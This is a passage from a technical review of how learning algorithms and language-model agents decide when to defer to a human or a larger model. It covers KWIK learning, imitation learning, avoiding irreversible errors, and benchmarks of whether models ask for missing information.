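In their example, applied to Ruth's mail, foreign clients send *d* kinds of message, which together make up a fraction 2ε of her old mail. On each kind, she says "yes" with probability either ½ + 4ε or ½ − 4ε, and the answer she gives less often has a loss of 1. The assistant may stop on only a fraction ε of the old mail, so it has to answer at least half of these messages. If it guesses which way she leans, it loses 4ε on average per answer, or 2ε overall, which is twice what it is allowed. To detect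 a lean of 4ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε² of her answers for each kind. Each kind makes up only 2ε/*d* of the old mail, so it needs on the order of *d*/ε³ old messages.

The bound is useful mainly for its rate of growth, because with the proof's constant of 1/4096 it requires only 39 old messages for *d* = 20 and ε = 0.05.

### Handing over for a stretch of steps

Goel and colleagues also analyse a variant in which the assistant can stop and let Ruth finish the thread. The guarantee then covers the cost of the whole thread, including any trouble the assistant caused before she took over. If her random choices have little effect on the final cost, the upper bound on the number of old threads improves to the 1/ε³ rate.

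They tested the handover on a simulated moon lander. The learner had 30 demonstrations without wind and 30 recordings, without the demonstrator's actions, from a version with wind and a stronger initial push. With three validators and θ = 2, it almost never handed over in calm conditions, but in wind it did so often enough to achieve a lower cost than a learner that never did. The result doesn't test the theorem. Squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at θ = 2, and the researchers chose the validators by a heuristic.

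The demonstrator may also hand control back. Cohen and colleagues describe a rule, published by Hoque and colleagues in 2021, that groups questions together because people often find a few in a row more convenient than the same number spread out. The learner starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. Suppose the estimates for six messages are 2, 12, 6, 11, 7 and 3 per cent. With a single threshold of 10 per cent, Ruth answers the second and fourth messages in two separate interruptions. With a second, lower threshold of 5 per cent, she answers four messages, the second to the fifth, in one sitting.

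Hoque and colleagues' evidence for this rule is experimental. But a designer could add the rule to the Bayesian imitator without weakening the guarantee about unlikely events, because Ruth herself acts during the extra steps. This would multiply the number of messages she answers by at most the length of the longest stretch.

### Experiments with language models and agents

Most experiments on deferral by language models replace the person with a larger model, so they leave out the burden of interrupting someone. The finest level of deferral is the token. *Token Level Routing Inference System for Edge Devices* (2025) describes Co-LLM, which trains a small model to estimate at each token whether it should defer to a larger one. The small model defers when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold controls how often it defers, but the method doesn't guarantee a limit on errors.

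Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, compared three units on the same task. A small model wrote news summaries of up to 20 tokens, and a larger model took over single tokens, everything after a chosen point, or the whole summary. They measured how quickly the summaries improved as the larger model wrote more tokens, relative to deferring at random:

| What the larger model takes over | Improvement over random deferral | Standard deviation |
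|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7.63% | 0.93 |
| Everything after one point | 2.35% | 4.03 |
| The whole summary (best of seven methods) | 0.35% | 3.50 |

Only the result for single tokens is clearly better than chance. The measure also favours small units, because it counts the tokens the larger model writes, not the number of interruptions. Ruth may find it more trouble to write two words in two places than a sentence in one place.

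The demonstrator has to be able to answer the kind of question the learner asks. In a second task, the learner planned a route through 50 cities and handed over to a conventional optimization program. The program can complete a partial route, but choosing a single city would take it about as long as planning the whole route. Rayan and Tewari therefore tested only the two larger units, and handing over partway did better than handing over whole routes (11.5 against 6.2 per cent).

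For agents that act over many steps, one question can cover a single action. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation and deferred an action to a larger model when its uncertainty about that action was high. The small model alone succeeded in 68 per cent of 400 tasks and the larger one, GPT-5.2, in 78 per cent. Together they reached 81 per cent with the best uncertainty measure, and the larger model made about 15 per cent of the decisions.

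Much of the gain came from having the larger model take over some steps, regardless of which ones. Deferring at random, with the same target number of calls, reached 77 per cent. The uncertainty measures were only moderately good at spotting bad steps. Given one bad step and one good one, the best measure gave the bad step a higher uncertainty score 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

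The tasks averaged about 24 steps in the calibration runs, so a person replacing the larger model would get three or four questions per task. If each step triggered a question independently of the others, only about 2 per cent of tasks would run without one. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold to produce a chosen average number of calls per episode, which limits the larger model's work but not the number of bad actions.

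*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) let a panel of four models give a whole answer only when all four agreed. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 95.6 to 99.5 per cent, and the panel still answered 85 per cent of the problems. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it answered a third and got them all right. That was only about ten problems, and a panel that was right 80 per cent of the time would get ten in a row about one time in nine. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the panel's unanimous answers were right only 77 per cent of the time, because the models shared some errors. An assistant has the same problem if its candidate policies all misjudge Ruth in the same way, whether it asks about tokens or threads.

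When a person answers the questions, how much each question covers also affects how long other work waits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that either accepts a language model's answer to a query or sends the query to a human expert with limited capacity. The system learns whether the model's answer was right only after the expert has handled the query, and each deferral lengthens the queue. It sorts answers into *K* confidence levels and learns how accurate each level is. If every level's accuracy is at least γ away from the point where deferring becomes worthwhile, the regret over *T* queries is on the order of *K* log *T*/γ. Otherwise, it is on the order of √(*KT*), up to logarithms. With ten levels, a million queries and γ = 0.1, these are about 1,400 and 3,200, ignoring constants. A whole query can wait in the queue while the system handles others, but a question about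 the next token holds up the rest of the text until someone answers it.

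## What carries over when predictions are actions

All five positions describe a learner that answers questions. Ruth's assistant sends its answers to clients, who then act on them, so its guarantee has to hold even as its replies keep changing the world. The table compares the five positions, with SAGE representing selective sampling.

| | KWIK learning | Mistake bound with abstention | Label-efficient prediction | Selective sampling | Bayesian imitator |
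|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs allowed | Any sequence | Any sequence | Any sequence | Any sequence | Any sequence, if the world doesn't react to who acted |
| When the learner sees a label | When it abstains | Every round | When it asks, at random | When it asks | When it defers |
| Who acts when it asks | Left open | Left open | The learner | The learner | The demonstrator |
| Must the truth be in the class? | Yes | Yes, apart from *l* exceptions | No | Yes | Yes |
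| Guarantee | Every answer is accurate | At most *k* wrong answers | Total loss close to that of the best rule | Few departures from the demonstrator's most likely answer | Very unlikely events stay unlikely |
| Limit on questions | A fixed number, the eluder dimension for exact yes-or-no labels | The extended Littlestone dimension, errors included | A budget chosen in advance | Low-margin inputs, plus a multiple of the eluder dimension | No fixed number, but the share of questions falls to zero |

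### When one reply changes the next message

Guarantees that cover any sequence of inputs still hold when the assistant's actions affect the mail it receives, but PAC guarantees don't. If a learner errs at rate ε on the demonstrator's inputs, the bound of *T*²ε errors over *T* steps becomes useless once *T* reaches 1/ε, because it then allows an error at every step. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that happens after 100 messages. Restarting the program every 20 messages keeps each run below that limit, but any damage to Ruth's reputation carries over from one run to the next.

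KWIK learning carries over best. Suppose Ruth follows one fixed rule in the hypothesis class, her labels are exact, and she writes the reply whenever the assistant abstains. The assistant then sends exactly the replies she would have sent. If her clients can't tell who wrote them, everything happens as it would have without the assistant.

A mistake bound still limits the number of errors, but one error may now determine the rewards at every later step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives an example with two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where every later step has a high reward, and the other leads to "Hell", where every later step has a low one. A learner that chooses Hell makes no further errors, because its actions there make no difference.

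Label-efficient prediction and SAGE limit regret on the states that the learner itself reached. This measure has the same weakness, as in the earlier case of the offended client. The learner in Hell does as well there as any policy would, so its regret stops growing after the first step. If we instead compare its rewards with those of a mentor who started in the same place and went to Heaven, its regret over *T* steps is *T* − 1.

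The Bayesian imitator's theorem on unlikely events compares whole histories, so it accounts for the loss of a client. RAVIOLI compares whole threads, but it requires a new thread to start after each one ends.

### Apprenticeship: a teacher who shows how it is done

The first link between these frameworks and learning to act comes from *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010). Ruth's assistant has been predicting Ruth, but the learner in this paper predicts how the world responds to its actions, and a teacher helps it when it does badly.

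The learner acts for one episode, using the plan its current model of the world rates best. If the teacher believes she has a better policy, she then carries out the task herself from the same starting point, and the learner sees a *trace* of every state, action and reward. The learner succeeds if the teacher did more than ε better than it in only a polynomial number of traces. It may do better than the teacher, since it doesn't have to copy her.

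Walsh and colleagues prove that this works whenever the learner can predict the world's transitions and rewards with a limited number of errors. Any KWIK learner qualifies, and so does any mistake-bounded learner for a deterministic world. In each episode, one of three things is likely to happen:

- If the learner's model misjudges the result of its own plan, carrying out the plan will probably take it to a state where the model is wrong, and it will learn from that.
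- If the model is right about the plan and the plan is about as good as the teacher's, the learner needs no help.
- If the model is right about the plan but the teacher does better, the model must underrate the teacher's policy, since the learner chose the plan that the model rated highest. Her trace will then probably pass through a state where the model is wrong.

The number of errors is limited, so the first and last cases can happen only a limited number of times.

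For example, a lock with 20 two-position tumblers has 1,048,576 settings. A KWIK learner on its own may have to try nearly all of them. A mistake-bounded learner may do even worse alone, because it predicts that the lock will stay shut and doesn't keep track of the settings it has tried. With a teacher, this prediction does no harm. One trace shows a setting that opens the lock, and each further trace shows that at least one tumbler doesn't matter, so the learner needs at most 20 further traces.

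The errors that a mistake bound permits are therefore acceptable in a learner that acts, if someone corrects them and restarts the task. Ruth could train her assistant this way on invented clients. With a real client, she can't go back to the first message and show how she would have handled the thread.

### When asking beats recorded examples

Copying someone from recorded examples, without asking them any questions, is called *behaviour cloning*. The *T*²ε bound makes it look unsuitable for long tasks, which helped motivate methods such as DAgger, where the learner acts and the demonstrator then labels the states it reached. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) questions this view of behaviour cloning by counting data in whole episodes.

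Suppose Ruth always follows one of *B* fixed policies, and the assistant has *N* of her old threads. A policy that departs from hers in more than a fraction *x* of threads would agree with all *N* by chance with probability at most (1 − *x*)^*N*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the old threads therefore departs from hers in at most a fraction

ln(*B*/δ) / *N*

of new threads. The length of a thread doesn't appear in this bound, because it counts a thread as bad from the first departure. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,400 threads, it is 1.2 per cent. No method can do better in general if its cost is the number of threads that the demonstrator labels, even if it may ask questions.

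But a learner needn't ask about whole threads. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, carries out its current policy for an episode, picks one step at random, asks what the demonstrator would have done there, and updates its policy. The total reward in an episode of *H* steps is at most *R*. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. After *N* questions, the learner's expected reward per episode is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below the demonstrator's by at most

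μ*H* · (ln *B* + 2 ln(1/δ)) / *N*.

Suppose a thread has 20 messages and is worth up to 20 points, and a wrong reply loses at most one point if Ruth repairs it. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, STAGGER's bound after 1,000 questions is 0.4 points per thread. For behaviour cloning, 1,000 of Ruth's old replies make up only 50 threads, so the argument above gives a bound of 6.7 points. Answering a question may take her more trouble than letting the assistant record a reply she was writing anyway. STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as answering a question takes well under *R*/μ times as much trouble, which is 20 times here.

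But if one wrong reply can lose the client, μ is 20, STAGGER's bound rises to 7.9 points, and its advantage disappears. STAGGER makes queries only after it has acted, so they help most where errors are easy to repair.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several tasks, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labelled states, but the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. They also propose a version that first discards the policies that contradict the demonstrator's old episodes, and then queries the demonstrator. Its guarantee is not much worse than the better of the guarantees for using old episodes alone or queries alone. This version would suit Ruth, who already has her old correspondence.

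Choosing the questions carefully can reduce the number of labels further. Cohen and colleagues report that Judah and colleagues (2014) reduced it from the order of *T*³/ε to the order of *T* log(*T*³/ε). For 20-step episodes and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is about 270 labels instead of 800,000. All these results assume a demonstrator who is deterministic or nearly so. Sekhari and colleagues showed that if she acts partly at random and the learner has to match her most likely action, learning from recorded examples can be exponentially worse than asking her.

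### Asking before an error that cannot be undone

Benjamin Plaut and co-authors study a learner that must ask its mentor first, because some errors cannot be repaired. It never sees how dangerous an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* first gives a negative result. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two actions. An adversary divides this range into sections and makes one action safe in each, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. A wrong action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is highest in the middle of a section.

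Suppose there are a million messages and 10,000 sections, and the risk of catastrophe from a wrong reply peaks at one in 20,000. An assistant that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. With an average risk of one in 40,000 per wrong reply, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000. A mentor who knows the safe action in every section runs no risk. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of messages, an adversary can push the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe arbitrarily close to zero.

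The positive result restricts the mentor's policy to a class that is learnable online. For two actions, this means a finite Littlestone dimension, or a weaker condition on the class if no small set of inputs is too likely to occur. It also assumes *local generalization*. If the mentor would take some action on one input, taking it on another input at distance *r* is at most *Lr* less safe than what she would do there, for some constant *L*. The algorithm has two parts:

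1. An ordinary label-efficient learner proposes an action. It asks the mentor about a random sample of inputs to improve its proposals.
2. The algorithm looks through the unfamiliar inputs it has asked about before and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is more than ε away, it asks the mentor and takes her action. Otherwise it takes the proposed one.

The first part limits the number of wrong actions, and the second limits the harm from each to *L*ε, because the mentor took the same action in a similar case. Suppose inputs have *n* features, the run has *T* steps, and the algorithm asks at random about *k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) of them, with ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)). The number of wrong actions is then on the order of *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)) · *d* log *T*, where *d* is the dimension of the class. Multiplying by *L*ε gives a total extra risk on the order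 of

*L* · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) · *d* log *T*.

This total falls to zero as *T* grows, even though the learner runs for longer. With two features and a million messages, the assistant asks about roughly 100,000 of them, chosen at random, and makes on the order of 10*d* log *T* wrong replies, each adding at most 0.01*L* to the risk. But if *L* and *d* are both 1, the bound on the total is 1.4, which guarantees nothing. The bound falls below 10 per cent only after more than 10¹⁵ messages, ignoring constants.

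#### From avoiding catastrophe to doing well

An assistant must do its work as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, with no resets. It divides this difference into two parts. The first is how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's in the states the learner reached, which is what ordinary regret measures. The second is how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached, assuming the mentor acts in both sets of states.

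The paper bounds the second part by applying local generalization to the next state. If the mentor took an action on a similar input, taking it here changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. The learner's history may still diverge from the mentor's, and every step after that could be worse, so the loss is at most *T* times the total chance of divergence. If that chance is 0.01 over a million messages, the loss is at most 10,000 messages' worth of reward.

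A regret bound that grows like √*T* would be useless here, since multiplying it by *T* gives more than the most that could be lost over the whole run. The total chance of divergence has to shrink as *T* grows, and the algorithm above achieves this. According to the paper, the result is the first guarantee its authors know of that the average loss falls to zero in such a world with infinitely many states.

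Local generalization is a demanding assumption for Ruth's mail. Suppose she declines an invitation with four days and 23 hours' notice and accepts one with five days and one hour. The notice is almost the same, but accepting leads to a very different next message than declining does. The assumption holds only if the features place the two invitations far apart. The paper discusses a similar case, in which cancer risk jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds three millimetres, and argues that a good encoding would not treat spots just above and just below that size as similar. The learner doesn't need to know the encoding, but it must measure distances in it perfectly, and the paper describes reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs as an open problem.

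Some assumption like local generalization is necessary. Without it, a single error can guarantee catastrophe, and the earlier paper shows that no learner can then reliably avoid it, even with a simple policy class and well-spread inputs. *Learning When Not to Learn* needs no mentor. Its learner explores only where an error can't be catastrophic, roughly where inputs are familiar enough, and abstains elsewhere. Its regret bound is also exponential in the number of features, so it is most useful when there are few of them.

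### How AI safety researchers took up KWIK learning

AI safety researchers became interested in KWIK learning as a way to predict people's judgements. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, included ambiguity identification in its research agenda. This is the problem of building a system that detects when its training data don't settle a new case. Such a system could answer in a person's place where its predictions are reliable and collect more of her answers where they aren't.

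KWIK learning fits the aim because it allows any sequence of inputs and doesn't average away a disastrous error. A KWIK learner also asks only about cases that come up, while learners that make up their own questions often ask people about strange cases from which they learn little.

An early objection to KWIK learning was that its bounds are hard to prove for anything richer than a small finite set of predictors or a linear class. Later work has mostly explained this difficulty without removing it. By Hanneke's theorem, no infinite class of yes-or-no rules has a finite limit on the number of questions a learner may need to ask. Even for a single neuron, the limit is exponential in the number of features. Better proofs can't get around these results, though the results concern worst-case inputs.

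Later methods handle richer classes by giving up part of the KWIK guarantee. SAGE may keep asking about undecided cases forever, the Bayesian imitator has no fixed limit on its questions, and Plaut's algorithms allow some errors. None of these results shows that a large neural network trained on a person's answers would ask when it should, so for such models researchers have to rely on experiments.

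### Whether trained models know when to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from early 2026 on 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, 1,131 in all. A model could ask for them through a tool that simulates a colleague. The tool uses another language model to check whether the question concerns one of the missing pieces. Reviewers tried to ensure that a model couldn't find or guess the missing pieces, and that it would fail if it lacked even one.

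The results for the database queries, with three attempts per task, were:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Missing pieces it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

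The models solved 67 to 85 per cent of the software tasks with full information and 1 to 9 per cent when they had to ask for what was missing. In KWIK terms, they answered many inputs on which they should have abstained. Most of the gaps became visible only as the model worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of missing pieces it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. An assistant that lists all its questions for Ruth before starting a thread would probably miss many gaps too.

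The benchmark may be harder than working with a real colleague, because the tool answers only questions that match a prepared list. Training can also reduce the models' failures. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding the gaps without asking too many irrelevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other.

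Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to train this kind of self-knowledge without human labels. A model makes up tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, judges each one eight times, and gets a reward in proportion to how much the judgements agree. After 30 rounds, the consistency of these judgements rose from 33.6 to 43.0 per cent for one model and from 39.2 to 48.3 per cent for another. A model that is consistently wrong about its abilities would also get the full reward, so the results on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions matter more. On that test, the two models' scores rose from 56 to 63 and from 62 to 68 out of 100.

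Learners with a small, explicit set of rules can report their progress more directly. *STAND* describes a learner that keeps a compact set of classifiers that are consistent with its examples, much like a version space, and shows a human instructor where it needs more teaching.

Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't settle whether to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer alone, for one point if right, or hand the question to an expert of stated accuracy and lose a stated number of points. With an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time and a deduction of 0.1 points, asking earns 0.7 points on average, so a model should ask only if it is less than 70 per cent confident.

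All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, but they mostly ignored the penalty for asking. With a waiting penalty of 1.5 points, a model scores at most −0.5 even if the expert answers correctly, whereas it scores zero if it answers wrongly itself. The models still asked on between 21 and 94 per cent of trials. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 to a rise of 6.

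Arithmetic was part of the problem. The models nearly always identified the larger of two numbers, but given the accuracies and costs they chose the better option only 59 to 69 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning cut the points lost through bad decisions by 59 to 87 per cent on new questions with costs in the range used in training. The models then became less consistent across situations in which asking was worth the same amount. Their earlier consistency may have come partly from hardly responding to the numbers.

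A simpler remedy was to let a fixed rule decide when to ask. In a second task, eight models answered each of 2,000 trivia questions or passed it to a larger model. A fixed rule that compared the expected scores of the two options earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used only a model's average accuracy on earlier questions, ignoring its confidence in each answer, did equally well. The gain therefore came from accounting for the penalty for asking, not from identifying doubtful answers. Most of the theorems also use a fixed rule outside the predictor to decide when to ask, but they require a reliable measure of doubt for each input, and the models' confidence added nothing in this experiment.
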